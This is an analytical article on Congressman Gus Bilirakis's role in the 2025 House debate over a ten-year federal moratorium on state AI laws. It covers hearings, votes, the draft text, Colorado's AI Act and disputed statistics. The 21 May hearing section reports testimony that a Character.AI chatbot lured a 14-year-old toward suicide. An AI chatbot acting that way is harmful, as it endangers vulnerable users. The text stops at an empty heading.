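# Gus Bilirakis on federal preemption of state AI laws

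## The subcommittee and the proposed ban on state AI laws, February to mid-May 2025

Gus Bilirakis is a Republican member of the US House of Representatives from Florida. He chairs the House Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade, which handles consumer protection and a good deal of technology law. In May 2025 House Republicans proposed a ten-year ban on states and localities enforcing laws that regulate artificial intelligence (AI), which both supporters and critics called the moratorium. Congress had passed no general law on AI by then, but several states had passed their own, so the moratorium would have removed most of the AI-specific rules in the country. Bilirakis held a hearing on AI three months before the proposal and another on 21 May, ten days after it. He also sat on the full committee that approved the moratorium.

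### Bilirakis and his subcommittee

Bilirakis has served in the House since 2007, according to the biographical note printed with *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an excerpt from his remarks in the magazine *Congressional Digest*. His subcommittee, part of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, covers interstate commerce, consumer protection, privacy and data security, product and vehicle safety, and the work of the Federal Trade Commission, the main federal consumer protection agency. Most AI products sold to the public fall under at least one of these subjects. As chair, he calls hearings and chooses their subjects, his side picks most of the witnesses, and he has a large say in which bills the subcommittee takes up. He cannot send a bill to the House floor, which takes a majority of the full committee. That committee's chair, Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, sets its agenda and can bring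 up a text without first passing it through a subcommittee, as he did with the moratorium.

### Preemption and a moratorium

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law on the same subject. It is based on the Constitution's supremacy clause, which places valid federal law above state law when the two conflict. Congress can preempt expressly, by stating in a statute that states may not regulate a subject. Courts can also infer preemption when nobody could obey both the state and federal rules, or when federal regulation leaves no room for state regulation.

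Preemption usually comes with a federal rule. For example, in car safety, which is also one of the subcommittee's subjects, once a federal standard covers some aspect of a car's performance, a state may keep a standard for that aspect only if it is identical. Buyers still have the federal standard even though states can't set a different one.

The moratorium proposed in 2025 was a form of preemption that would have suspended state enforcement without setting a federal standard. States could have kept their AI laws and passed new ones, but state officials could not have enforced them for ten years. Older federal statutes, such as the ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, would still have applied to AI companies. A politician can therefore favor preemption and still oppose a moratorium, and at least one member of the committee took roughly that view in May.

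### The hearing of 12 February 2025

The subcommittee's first hearing of the new Congress was about AI in factories. Four witnesses testified: Jason Oxman of the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association; Jeff Kinder of the design software company Autodesk; Barbara Humpton, head of Siemens in the United States; and Elisabeth Reynolds, an MIT professor who had advised President Biden on manufacturing. The transcript in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *AI in Manufacturing* (2025) shows the usual partisan split in questioning, with Democrats putting most of their questions to Reynolds and only one Republican, Kat Cammack of Florida, asking her anything.

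Bilirakis called it "an educational hearing" and spoke enthusiastically about self-driving vehicles, which he said would help people with disabilities, including himself, and about software that finds weak points in supply chains before a shock hits. He said Congress's job was to "provide a pathway for these innovators to succeed." He tied American leadership in the century ahead to the country's ability to promote new technologies and get them into its factories.

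He also said that generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, was dominating the headlines but was "only a specific use case" of a much broader technology. He named the Chinese company DeepSeek, which he accused of passing Americans' personal data to the Chinese Communist Party. In his questions, he asked Humpton why manufacturing AI should be viewed differently. She answered that consumer systems draw on large amounts of data from many sources, while a factory system learns from its own sensors in a closed setting. Her example was a car plant that defines what a perfect door looks like and compares every door on the line with it.

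Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, suggested that the two kinds of AI probably needed quite different rules, a conclusion Bilirakis had left unstated. Humpton agreed that clear definitions would help Congress see where the risks lay, and said that with consumer AI, "we are running dramatic risks across our entire society." The moratorium that followed made no such distinction and covered both chatbots and door inspection systems.

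Bilirakis did not mention state AI laws in his opening statement or his questions. The closest anyone came to the subject was about two-thirds of the way through the hearing, when Russell Fry of South Carolina asked Humpton whether "fragmented legal requirements" across states and countries made it harder for manufacturers to adopt AI. She replied that her team was "burning a lot of calories" keeping track of federal, state and local rules, as well as rules around the world. This was a mild complaint about the work involved, and she did not ask Congress to override state laws. Oxman objected to state and county permit requirements that hold up energy projects for data centers, but none of the five recommendations in his opening statement dealt with state AI laws.

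Obernolte, who had co-chaired a bipartisan House task force on AI, asked Oxman what its report had got right and wrong. Oxman praised the report's attention to foreign competition and worker training and wished it had said more about energy. Neither man mentioned the report's chapter titled "Federal Preemption of State Law", which is reprinted in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *AI in the Everyday* (2025), the record of a hearing that June.

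Bilirakis spoke in favor of some technology regulation. When Kathy Castor, a Florida Democrat, expressed regret that two bills on children's online safety and privacy had failed in the previous Congress, he told her they would pass that year and called them a "top priority."

### The text of 11 May

Guthrie released the moratorium on Sunday 11 May, two days before the committee was to vote on it. It was one subsection of a much larger package for budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures with a simple majority instead of the 60 votes most contested bills need. Hendrix (2025), in *US House Committee Advances 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Regulation*, identifies the provision as section 43201. It was in Subtitle C, the communications part of the package, next to plans to auction radio spectrum.

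The section gave the Department of Commerce $500 million to modernize federal computer systems, partly with AI. Under the ban that followed, "no State or political subdivision thereof may enforce any law or regulation regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems for ten years from enactment (House Energy and Commerce Committee, 2025). The ban did not depend on a state accepting any of this money.

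The definitions were broad. An AI system was any software, hardware or tool that runs even partly on AI. An automated decision system was any computational process, including ordinary statistical modeling and data analytics, that produces a score, classification or recommendation to replace or materially influence human judgment. Credit scoring and a spreadsheet formula that ranks job applicants would both fit the second definition.

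The exceptions came as a rule of construction with three conditions. A state could go on enforcing a law that met them:

- The law's primary purpose and effect is to remove legal obstacles to AI or help its deployment, or to streamline procedures such as licensing, zoning and procurement so that adoption becomes easier.
- The law places no substantive requirement on AI, for instance on design, performance, data handling, documentation or liability, unless federal law imposes that requirement or a generally applicable law imposes it in the same way on comparable systems that do not use AI.
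- Any fee or bond under the law is reasonable, reflects actual costs, and treats AI like comparable systems.

The three conditions were joined by "and", so a law had to meet all of them, which made the second one awkward. The drafters evidently meant to spare generally applicable laws, which cover conduct whatever the technology, such as a ban on deceptive business practices. But the primary purpose of such a ban is not to help AI spread, so on a literal reading it would fail the first condition. The ban's defenders would have had to argue that it never counted as a law "regulating" AI. That is probably the better reading, but a company facing a state lawsuit would have had good reason to argue the other one. Inside Global Tech, a legal blog, described the carve-out simply as one for laws that promote AI adoption.

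### Colorado's AI Act as a test case

Colorado's AI Act shows what the text would have done in practice. The state passed it in 2024, and as of May 2025 it was due to take effect on 1 February 2026. It covers "high-risk" systems, which make, or are a substantial factor in making, important decisions about a person's education, job, loan, housing, insurance, health care, legal services or essential government services. Developers of these systems and businesses that use them must take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, which is unlawful unequal treatment that results from their use.

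Under the act, a large employer that screens job applicants with a scoring model must run a risk management program, assess the model's impact every year, and tell applicants that it is using the model. If the model contributes to a rejection, the employer must explain why, let the applicant correct wrong data, and offer an appeal, with human review where feasible. The company that built the model must supply the documentation the employer needs to meet these requirements. Only the state attorney general can enforce the act, so applicants cannot sue under it.

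The scoring model is an automated decision system under the moratorium's definition, and the act explicitly regulates it, so the ban applies unless an exception covers the act, and none does. The act fails the first condition because its purpose is to prevent discrimination by adding duties. Its impact assessments and notices are substantive requirements that no federal law imposes. They are also not generally applicable, since an employer who rejects people on a hunch does not have to do an impact assessment. Had the moratorium become law in the summer of 2025, Colorado's attorney general could not have begun enforcing the act until 2035.

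Colorado's ordinary ban on hiring discrimination would most likely have survived, because it applies whether or not an employer uses software. A rejected applicant could still have brought a claim under it, but without the notice that a model had scored her, the explanation, or the assessment on file, all of which would help her discover the discrimination.

### The markup of 13 and 14 May

The full committee's markup, at which members amend a text and vote on sending it forward, ran from 2 p.m. on 13 May until after 4 p.m. the next day. Members spent much of that time on Medicaid and the rest of the health subtitle. Democrats offered five amendments to the communications subtitle, on subjects from emergency call systems to broadband subsidies. The only one on state AI laws came from Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the committee's senior Democrat, who moved to strike the moratorium.

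Pallone called the ban an "unprecedented giveaway to Big Tech", as Privacy Daily's *House Commerce Passes AI Moratorium Text Despite Mounting State Opposition* (2025) reported, and said it would leave states powerless against AI-driven threats. Scott Peters, a California Democrat, supported the amendment and objected to the length of the ban, but he thought preemption might be appropriate for AI, according to *Markup of Budget Reconciliation Text* (2025). This unsigned summary of the debate also gives the fullest account of the Republican case.

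Obernolte made most of that case. He said he wanted AI regulated at the federal level and warned of a "patchwork" of differing state laws. He also argued that the moratorium supported the purpose of the $500 million, because the government should not have to satisfy many separate state rules while bringing AI into its own operations. A memo by the Washington lobbying firm Kountoupes Denham Carr & Reid, *House Energy and Commerce Full Committee Reconciliation Markup* (2025), likewise describes Republicans defending preemption as necessary for federal modernization.

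This argument could help the moratorium survive the Senate's Byrd Rule, which keeps provisions without a real budgetary purpose out of reconciliation bills. A letter on behalf of state legislatures had already warned the committee that the moratorium might break that rule. But the argument is weak as an account of what the text did, because a ban meant to protect federal computer systems would not need to stop Colorado from regulating a private employer.

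Obernolte also told members that the moratorium would last only until Congress passed a law that itself preempted state AI laws, but the ban's wording did not tie its end to such a law. Congress could have replaced the ban early, or passed nothing and left it in force for the full ten years. Guthrie also spoke of a single national standard that the parties would write together, but the text before the committee did not contain one.

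Pallone's amendment failed by 24 votes to 29, and the subtitle then passed by 29 to 24, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Full Committee Markup* (2025). Bilirakis almost certainly voted with his party both times. The committee had 30 Republicans and 24 Democrats, and both votes followed party lines, so at most one Republican was missing each time. On another Democratic amendment to the same subtitle, which also failed by 24 to 29, the committee's *Roll Call Vote # 12* (2025) records Bilirakis voting no and another Floridian, Neal Dunn, not voting. Unless he left the room afterwards, Bilirakis voted to keep the moratorium and then to approve the subtitle that contained it. The first vote is better evidence of his position on the moratorium because the second also covered spectrum auctions, which the summary of the debate valued at $88 billion.

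There is no sign that Bilirakis gave his reasons. The summary names two Republicans who spoke against Pallone's amendment, Obernolte and Laurel Lee of Florida, both members of Bilirakis's subcommittee. Its account of the debate does not mention Bilirakis, although a summary can leave out a short remark.

The package went next to the House Budget Committee, which voted it down on 16 May as Republican holdouts demanded deeper spending cuts. *Proposed federal moratorium on US state-level AI regulation passes House committee*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, reported that lawmakers planned to revive the package quickly.

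## What Bilirakis argued at the hearing of 21 May 2025

### The hearing and its witnesses

Bilirakis convened the subcommittee again on 21 May 2025, a week after the markup ended, for a hearing titled "AI Regulation and the Future of U.S. Leadership". The reconciliation package was advancing again by then. Guthrie and Pallone had spent most of the night at the House Rules Committee, which prepares bills for the floor, and colleagues read their opening statements for them.

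Four witnesses testified, according to the transcript in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *AI Regulation and the Future of U.S. Leadership* (2026). Sean Heather handles international regulation for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. Adam Thierer is a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. Marc Bhargava is a managing director at General Catalyst, a venture capital firm that has invested in the AI developers Anthropic and Mistral. Amba Kak, the Democrats' witness, helps run the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies.

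Obernolte thanked Bilirakis for scheduling the hearing and said it "predates our markup last week." He presumably meant that the planning predated the markup, since the hearing came after the vote. Yvette Clarke, a New York Democrat, thought the committee should have held the discussion before voting on the moratorium.

State laws were on the hearing's agenda by 19 May. In their memo for the hearing, quoted in the R Street Institute's *Pro-industry witnesses warn against regulatory ‘squeeze’ on AI innovation*, the Republican staff asked how far a "patchwork of state-level AI laws" was undermining American competitiveness. They also asked about China and the EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law that sets duties for AI systems according to their risk. Bilirakis discussed China and Europe but did not address state laws.

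### The opening statement

Bilirakis said that AI, like any technology, "can be weaponized when it is in the wrong hands", but that "longstanding laws that protect consumers" already regulated it. Because of AI's potential, he argued, Congress "must be careful when we impose additional obligations on AI developers and deployers" (the companies that build AI systems and the organizations that use them). The word "when" allows for new obligations, but he didn't say which ones he would accept.

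He then said that small start-ups made up much of the AI market and that "heavyhanded regulations" could stop one of them from growing into the country's next great company. If Congress failed to protect both citizens and American leadership, he argued, it risked ceding that leadership to China, "which is close on our heels." Bhargava later supported the claim that China was close, telling members that many Chinese models were 85 to 90 percent of the way to the best American ones. Heather's figures showed a much wider gap in private AI investment, which in 2024 was about 12 times as high in the United States as in China. Neither comparison measures how much difference regulation would make.

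Bilirakis ended with a warning about Europe. He said that other economies were "eager to write the global AI rule book", often to their own detriment. In his view, the EU AI Act had many of the "innovation-chilling effects" of the GDPR, the EU data protection law in force since 2018. He also wanted Congress to watch whether Europe used such laws "to unfairly target American companies."

Bilirakis did not mention state laws or the moratorium in either his prepared text or his spoken remarks, which differed only in small asides. The House Energy and Commerce Committee published the prepared text as *Chairman Bilirakis Delivers Opening Statement at Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade*. All his examples of overregulation were European, and Congress was the only American legislature he asked to be careful.

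His argument could easily be used to support the moratorium. If existing laws are enough and new ones do damage, Colorado's AI Act looks like a mistake too. But Bilirakis did not criticize state laws directly, as Guthrie did in a statement that another member read out a few minutes later. Readers of The Washington Times (2025) could have missed this difference, because the paper quoted Bilirakis on existing law and China in the middle of an article about the moratorium.

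### Whether existing law is enough

Bilirakis didn't name the longstanding laws he had in mind, but Thierer listed civil rights law and the bans on unfair and deceptive business practices. His written statement, *Adam Thierer Testimony* (2025), added product recall powers, product defect law and common law remedies. He also cited a 2023 joint statement in which the heads of four federal enforcement agencies noted their authority over automated systems. He cited April 2024 advice from the Massachusetts attorney general that the state's consumer protection, anti-discrimination and data security laws apply to AI "just as they would in any other context."

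This is good evidence that existing law covers AI, but weaker evidence that anyone will enforce it. Pallone asked in his statement who would enforce even a new federal AI law while the Trump administration was firing technical experts and weakening independent commissions, and the same doubt applies to existing laws. Clarke pointed to the administration's attempt to remove the Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The Massachusetts guidance concerns state law, and under the moratorium residents could have relied on it only if the awkwardly drafted exception for generally applicable laws worked as intended.

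Kak's main objection was that general laws are usually enforced after someone has been hurt. Without state AI laws, she said, people would have to rely on costly, slow and complicated litigation, and some harms cannot be remedied. Her example was Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Orlando, Florida, who killed himself in 2024 after becoming attached to a chatbot made by Character.AI. Kak said the chatbot had "lured" him into killing himself. An Associated Press article in the hearing record cites a similar account from a lawsuit against the company.

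Two Florida Democrats, Castor and Darren Soto, also spoke about the case. Kak told Soto that such harms "can't be remedied after the fact" and that she wanted rules to keep products like this from being built. She also suggested requiring chatbots to tell users, and periodically remind them, that they are talking to a machine. Bilirakis, also from Florida, did not comment on Setzer's death during the hearing.

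The prospect of a lawsuit can make a company careful beforehand, so prevention and remedy are less distinct than Kak suggested. Two of her examples also support Bilirakis's argument, since both show federal officials applying existing law to AI or to the data behind it. The FTC had acted against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over facial recognition that misidentified shoppers, and against Amazon for keeping children's voice recordings too long. Kak argued that if general rules were enough, "we wouldn't see the reckless proliferation" of AI products that exploit children (also reported in Gross, 2025, *Congress begins considering first federal AI regulations*). But such products could also proliferate if regulators enforced adequate laws slowly or timidly.

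Two other cases she raised fit Bilirakis's claim less well. In Arkansas an automated system cut the home care of 4,000 disabled people, and in Michigan another falsely accused 40,000 people of unemployment insurance fraud. Laws that protect consumers from businesses do little in such cases, because the decisions concerned public benefits and the people affected were not customers.

Bilirakis evidently did not think existing law covered everything. Two days before the hearing, President Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which requires online platforms to remove sexual images posted without the subject's consent, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a victim's request. Guthrie described it in his statement as a narrow law that filled a gap in existing law, and Bilirakis called it "a major accomplishment by this committee." His claim about existing law is easier to defend if it means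 existing law handles most problems and Congress should add to it sparingly.

### The 83 percent figure

Bilirakis's first question, to Heather, was again about Europe. He said that since the GDPR took effect, American companies had paid 83 percent of all fines levied by European regulators. He asked whether Europe was targeting American innovators, and whether it would use the AI Act "for similar ends."

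He seemed to think the figure was Heather's, but it does not appear in Heather's spoken statement or written testimony, *AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership* (2025). The likely source is *Europe's GDPR Fines Against US Firms Are Unfair and Disproportionate* (Castro, 2025), a commentary published the month before by the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. It put all GDPR fines up to March 2025 at €5.65 billion and fines on US firms at €4.68 billion, or 83 percent.

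The percentage is a share of the money fined, and a few very large fines make up most of it. The law firm CMS had recorded 2,245 fines by 1 March 2025, according to its *What has happened so far, expressed in numbers* (2025). The ten largest in CMS's *Numbers and Figures* (2026) include six on Meta and its subsidiary WhatsApp, totalling about €2.7 billion, as well as €310 million for LinkedIn and €290 million for Uber. With a €746 million fine on Amazon from 2021, these nine fines come to about €4.1 billion, or 87 percent of Castro's American total. The figure is therefore weak evidence about the small start-ups Bilirakis wanted to protect.

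It also doesn't show that regulators treated American companies unfairly. The maximum GDPR fine rises with a company's worldwide revenue, and most of the largest online platforms in Europe are American. TikTok, which has a Chinese parent company, received two of the ten largest fines.

Castro anticipated this objection and pointed out that the United States supplied only 10 percent of the EU's imports of information and communications services in 2021. But that figure probably understates how much business American companies do in Europe. When Meta's Irish subsidiary sells advertising to a German company, trade statistics generally count the sale as trade within the EU. A fair test would compare penalties for similar violations by American and European companies of similar size.

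Bilirakis's word "paid" was also wrong, because it implied that European governments had collected the money. By May 2026, courts had annulled, or companies were still contesting, about €2.8 billion of the €7.1 billion in fines announced since 2018, according to a risk advisory firm's analysis in PPC Land's *Eight years of GDPR* (2026). A Luxembourg court annulled the Amazon fine in March 2026 because the regulator had never assessed whether Amazon was negligent, though the court did not dispute that Amazon had broken the law. Without that fine, the American share in Castro's figures falls only to about 80 percent, so Bilirakis was roughly right about the share.

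Heather answered that Europe was targeting American companies and had "fallen in love with fines." He traced the habit to competition law, where the European Commission, the EU's executive, fines companies more for abusing a dominant position than for joining a cartel, which he considered the worse offense. His employer, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, reported the next month in *Arbitrary & Abusive* (2025) that 12 cases of single companies abusing their position had brought €12.98 billion in fines over the previous decade, €12.42 billion of it from American companies. Over the same period, 41 cartel cases had brought €9.56 billion.

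However, only a company that dominates a market can abuse its dominance, and the dominant companies in digital markets are mostly American. Heather expected the same pattern under the AI Act, which allows fines of up to 7 percent of worldwide revenue. He acknowledged that European courts had annulled or reduced some of the earlier fines.

### Regulation and Europe's technology sector

Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, disputed the broader claim that regulation explains Europe's weakness in technology. She called the choice between innovation and regulation a false one. She said Europe has no Google, Apple or Meta of its own mainly because it has done less than the United States to fund basic research, attract skilled immigrants, treat bankrupt founders leniently and encourage risk-taking. All three companies were already giants when the GDPR took effect, which supports her view.

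She put this to Bhargava, who agreed with much of it. He said Europe has fragmented markets and 24 official languages, but in many cases it also has too much regulation. Companies his firm had backed there, he said, had sent auditors material on three AI models and waited more than a year without really hearing back.

He gave Guthrie another example, saying that a clause in the AI Act requires datasets to be free of errors. He said he had never seen such a dataset in more than a decade of work in technology. The final text of the act requires error-free data only "to the best extent possible."

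When Bilirakis spoke, the AI Act had been in force for nine months, but only its first provisions applied, chiefly bans on a few practices. His remark about chilling effects was therefore mostly a prediction based on the GDPR. The Commission conceded part of his point in November 2025, when it proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would loosen parts of the GDPR and change the AI Act. Talks on the AI Act changes had produced no agreement when PPC Land described them in May 2026, and the act was still due to apply in full on 2 August 2026.

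The Commission's powers over the largest AI developers did take effect that day. Under the act it can now evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine their providers up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The act's rules for these models apply to providers of any nationality, so whether the Commission treats American companies unfairly, as Bilirakis feared, will depend on how it enforces the rules.

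### The question to Bhargava

Bilirakis used the rest of his time to ask Bhargava what investors and start-ups were already doing about the risks of AI, and how government could work "with, rather than against, AI innovators" while protecting consumers. Bhargava mostly described General Catalyst's own practices. He said that before investing in an AI company, the firm looks at how the company collects and filters its training data, examines the systems it uses for training, and stress-tests the model's output. It also asks the founders to write down what harm their product could do. His only comment on the government's role was that the firm encouraged federal "frameworks and standards and guidelines."

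These checks are voluntary and cover only companies that want General Catalyst's money. The firm also profits when those companies grow, so it has some reason to be lenient with them. Bilirakis did not ask what would happen at a company whose investors skipped such checks.

Bhargava was more specific about government's role when other members questioned him. He told Diana Harshbarger, a Tennessee Republican, that health care AI would be a good fit for a sandbox, a supervised trial in which officials, companies and investors watch a product in use and develop rules from what they learn. His example was Hippocratic AI, a company in his firm's portfolio that makes software for nurses. Bilirakis was interested and said he had recently held a roundtable where nurses talked about being overworked.

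Laurel Lee asked Bhargava whether model cards should be voluntary, required only for high-risk uses, or required across the industry. Model cards are short documents that describe an AI model's purpose, limits and training data. Bhargava said the government should require them, provided the demands were minimal and officials had the staff to evaluate what companies sent in.

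## The dispute over state-by-state rules at the same hearing

State AI laws, which Bilirakis left out of his opening statement, took up much of the rest of the hearing. Obernolte said the hearing had "kind of turned into a debate about the proposed moratorium." Republicans and three of the four witnesses argued that differing state rules hold back AI companies. Democrats and Kak replied that Congress had nothing ready to replace those rules.

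### The case against a patchwork

Guthrie made the general case against state-by-state rules in a statement that John Joyce, a Pennsylvania Republican, read for him. According to the House Energy and Commerce Committee transcript, he said there had been over 1,000 AI bills across the country since January, with widely varying definitions, requirements and means of enforcement. He argued that a start-up facing 50 sets of rules would struggle against established companies that can afford to comply with them all.

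Thierer, who gave the most detail on definitions, told Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, that legislators had no good answers about what counts as a "developer", a "deployer" or a "consequential decision", and that state bills define "artificial intelligence" differently. These definitions determine whether a law applies, so a company may have duties in one state and none in the next for the same product.

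Heather complained that states were copying Europe, and said legislators in Colorado, California, Texas and Virginia had introduced rules that echo the EU AI Act. Kak answered that Colorado's law requires little more than disclosures and impact assessments, and later said that state laws and European law "have nothing in common." That is an overstatement, because both Colorado's act and the EU's put special duties on systems they class as high-risk. But the European model spread more slowly than Heather feared. Virginia's governor vetoed an AI bill, as Guthrie mentioned, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* reports that no state passed a law as broad as Colorado's in 2025.

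Bhargava had founded a digital-asset company, which the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase later bought. He said it had struggled against a larger rival because it lacked the lawyers to work through the rules state by state. His was the only first-hand account of state rules hurting a start-up, and it was about financial products. The day before the hearing, Keesing and Sunderland (2025), in *Critical Questions for the House Hearing Examining a Federal Restriction*, had urged members to ask for "concrete, verifiable examples" of state AI laws that had caused a start-up to fail or delayed a product, but no witness gave one.

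Evans, of Colorado, read out criticisms of his state's AI Act, including a warning that it "creates a complex compliance regime", and then said they came from Jared Polis, the Democratic governor who had signed it. Evans had voted against the act as a state legislator. Thierer added that Polis had tried and failed to get the law revised, and now supported a federal moratorium.

Polis's doubts about the law deserve some weight, because he signed it and had little reason to exaggerate its faults. But he had also asked Congress for a "cohesive federal approach", which the moratorium did not contain. Guthrie and Thierer cited other governors with doubts, among them Gavin Newsom of California, who had vetoed a major AI bill in 2024. Vetoes like his show that states can stop bills they consider excessive without help from Congress.

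### How many bills became law

Thierer had used the count of 1,000 bills before the hearing, in a Lawfare article with Kevin Frazier (2025) that put the rate at almost eight new bills a day. *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, published by his own R Street Institute, noted that the total included a few bills that were not state bills. The bigger problem is that the figure counts bills, which impose no duties on anyone until they become law.

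Most state AI bills did not become law. *Debunking The Deregulators* (Winters and Weiland, 2025), written for the Consumer Federation of America, which opposed the moratorium, cites a Vanderbilt University database of 1,065 state AI bills active in 2025. Governors had signed 219 of them, or 21 percent, by mid-August. An official of the National Conference of State Legislatures gave a lower figure, about 100 laws from roughly 1,000 bills, PYMNTS reported. The two counts presumably treat borderline measures differently.

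Many of the bills would not have regulated AI companies even if they had passed. Some set up task forces or paid for training. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) found 210 bills, in 42 states, that could affect how private companies develop or use AI. A tracker kept by the privacy association IAPP, which Winters and Weiland also cite, listed only bills that apply to private organizations generally and not to a single sector. In July it had 56 such bills, six of which had passed.

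Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, arrived at a similar number in *Mythbusting the supposed “1,000+ AI state bills that would hobble innovation”*. He estimated that about 40 percent of the bills were not really about AI and about 90 percent of the rest put no specific requirements on developers. By those estimates, about 60 of every 1,000 bills would have put specific requirements on developers.

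These figures show that "1,000 bills" is a poor measure of regulation, but companies may still have had reason to worry. State laws accumulate, so a count of new laws in 2025 leaves out Colorado's 2024 law, the one that worried witnesses most. A single law in a large state can also change a product nationwide. By March 2026, legislators had introduced over 800 more AI bills in 44 states and Washington, D.C., according to the Free State Foundation's *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026).

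Thierer called the pressure from state rules the "Sacramento effect", after California's capital. But 136 of the 219 new laws came from states that Trump won in 2024, and California ranked twelfth by number of bills signed. Republican legislatures were helping to create the patchwork of state laws that Republicans in Congress wanted to stop, though a count of laws doesn't show which states had the most demanding ones.

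Kak used the bill count differently. She told members that about half of the states' proposals concerned deepfakes, meaning fake images, video or audio of real people. Few companies would defend those, so on her account much of the patchwork did not harm honest businesses. Her figure looks too high for 2025. University of Florida's *Mapping State AI Regulation in 2025* identified themes among more than 1,000 bills, and the most common was government's own handling of AI, with 223. Her claim fits the bills that passed better, because deepfake measures were the most common AI bills that governors signed that year, as the title of MultiState's *Deepfake Legislation in 2025 Dominates State AI Bills Signed into Law* indicates.

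### What compliance would cost

Guthrie gave the only estimate of compliance costs in euros or dollars at the hearing. He said a company would need €330,000 to comply with just one requirement of the EU AI Act, and attributed this to "a study" he did not name. The number matches the top of a range in a 2021 study for the European Commission, led by the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank. That study estimated that a company would spend €193,000 to €330,000 to set up a quality management system, the internal procedures that the act requires of firms building high-risk AI. The estimate applied to companies with no existing system, and it predates the final text of the act by three years.

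Heather repeated the figure when Evans asked him what a patchwork of state laws would cost. He then conceded that he didn't know of good data on the cost of complying with Colorado's law, which was still more than eight months from taking effect, and that it was "very early days" for such estimates. Without that data, the argument about cost relied on analogy.

A hypothetical ten-person company shows where the costs would probably arise. It sells software for scoring job applicants, and its customers are employers in Colorado, Illinois and a third state with no AI hiring law. Colorado's act requires the company itself to take reasonable care against discrimination and give its customers documentation. Illinois puts the duties on employers. *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation* (Haykel 2025) describes the state's 2024 law as barring employers from using AI that discriminates against protected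 groups or uses zip codes as a proxy for them, and requiring them to notify employees when they use AI in employment decisions. The company's Illinois customers will therefore want proof that the software complies and a notice to hand out. In the third state, only ordinary discrimination law applies.

The company can meet all of these requirements with one product by removing zip codes, testing the scores for discriminatory results, and giving every customer the same notice and documentation. Nothing Colorado requires is illegal in Illinois. Most of the extra money goes to paperwork and to lawyers, who must work out which definitions cover the software.

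If that came to $30,000 a year in each of the two states with AI laws, it would take 6 percent of the revenue of a company with $1 million in sales and 0.006 percent for one with $1 billion. These amounts are invented, but any cost that was the same for both companies would take a larger share of the smaller one's revenue, which supports Guthrie and Bhargava's point about small firms. More than 20 states introduced bills on automated decisions in 2025, according to the accounting firm KPMG (2025). At $30,000 each, twenty such laws would take 60 percent of the small company's revenue, although overlap between them should make each additional one cheaper.

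The moratorium would have removed these costs. Haykel, who works for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, thought it would probably void the Illinois law. The company would still have been wise to test for discrimination, because applicants could sue its customers under general law. But a federal law with one set of definitions and duties would have saved much of the same legal expense and kept the notice to employees. Haykel accepted that preemption could spare small businesses high compliance costs, but he objected to the lack of a federal replacement.

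### Obernolte's defense of the moratorium

Obernolte used nearly all of his five minutes to answer the moratorium's critics. He rejected the charge that it was a gift to the largest technology companies, arguing that they could cope with a thousand state laws but "two innovators in a garage" could not. He said nobody wanted the moratorium to last ten years and that he would "love to see this be months, not years." In his view, the ten-year length was meant to give everyone a reason to negotiate a federal law.

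Trahan had argued the opposite earlier that morning, calling the ban "another disincentive" for Congress to act. The two were considering how the ban would affect different groups. A ban on state enforcement would push those who want AI regulation, including Democrats and state officials, to settle for a federal law, because they would have nothing else. It would also take pressure off companies that mainly want relief from state laws, because they would already have it. Congress usually needs both groups to pass a bill like this, and the ban would have given companies preemption at the start, which is the main thing Congress can offer them in exchange for accepting new duties.

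Obernolte's best argument came from data privacy, where Congress had tried for years to pass a national standard. He said the main opponents were the states, which "got out ahead of us" and now felt ownership of their own rules. He expected states to resist a federal AI law too if they built up their own AI laws first. Trahan and Pallone blamed the failure of the most recent privacy bill on Republican leaders who gave in to lobbying by technology companies. Both explanations can be true, since different opponents stopped different bills. But Obernolte treated state resistance purely as an obstacle, when a state may resist because the federal bill would leave its residents with weaker protection.

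He was most impatient with the claim that the moratorium would override consumer protection law. He told critics to read the bill, which he said let states keep enforcing any law that "does not specifically target AI". That was less certain than he suggested, because the exception was awkwardly drafted and it is hard to say whether some laws specifically target AI. Haykel, for example, thought the ban might void the Texas privacy law, which is not an AI law but lets people opt out of some fully automated profiling.

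Heather's reply to Marc Veasey, a Texas Democrat, ran into the same difficulty. Veasey had described a Washington Post investigation that found New Orleans police secretly using facial recognition in ways inconsistent with a city ordinance. Heather said that rules already existed and that this sounded like "an enforcement issue, not an AI issue." But the moratorium would have suspended enforcement by cities as well as states. Haykel rated a similar Maine law on facial recognition as possibly void.

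Thierer cited as a precedent the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which stopped states from imposing certain taxes on the internet. He said an AI moratorium would work in a similar way, giving innovators "breathing space". He had already promoted the idea in *Comments of R Street Institute on a Learning Period Moratorium*, which he sent to the committee's privacy working group on 3 April, more than five weeks before Guthrie released the text.

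Keesing and Sunderland had objected in advance that the 1998 act was narrow and dealt only with taxes. The AI moratorium could have left people unprotected from harm, whereas the 1998 act cost states tax revenue. The moratorium would also have stopped enforcement of existing laws, but the 1998 act let states that already taxed internet access continue. The act's history also suggests that a temporary ban can become permanent. Congress first passed it for three years, extended it repeatedly and made it permanent in 2016. Bhargava preferred a different precedent, the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which he credited with replacing a patchwork of state internet laws with a national framework.

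### Objections to acting before a federal law exists

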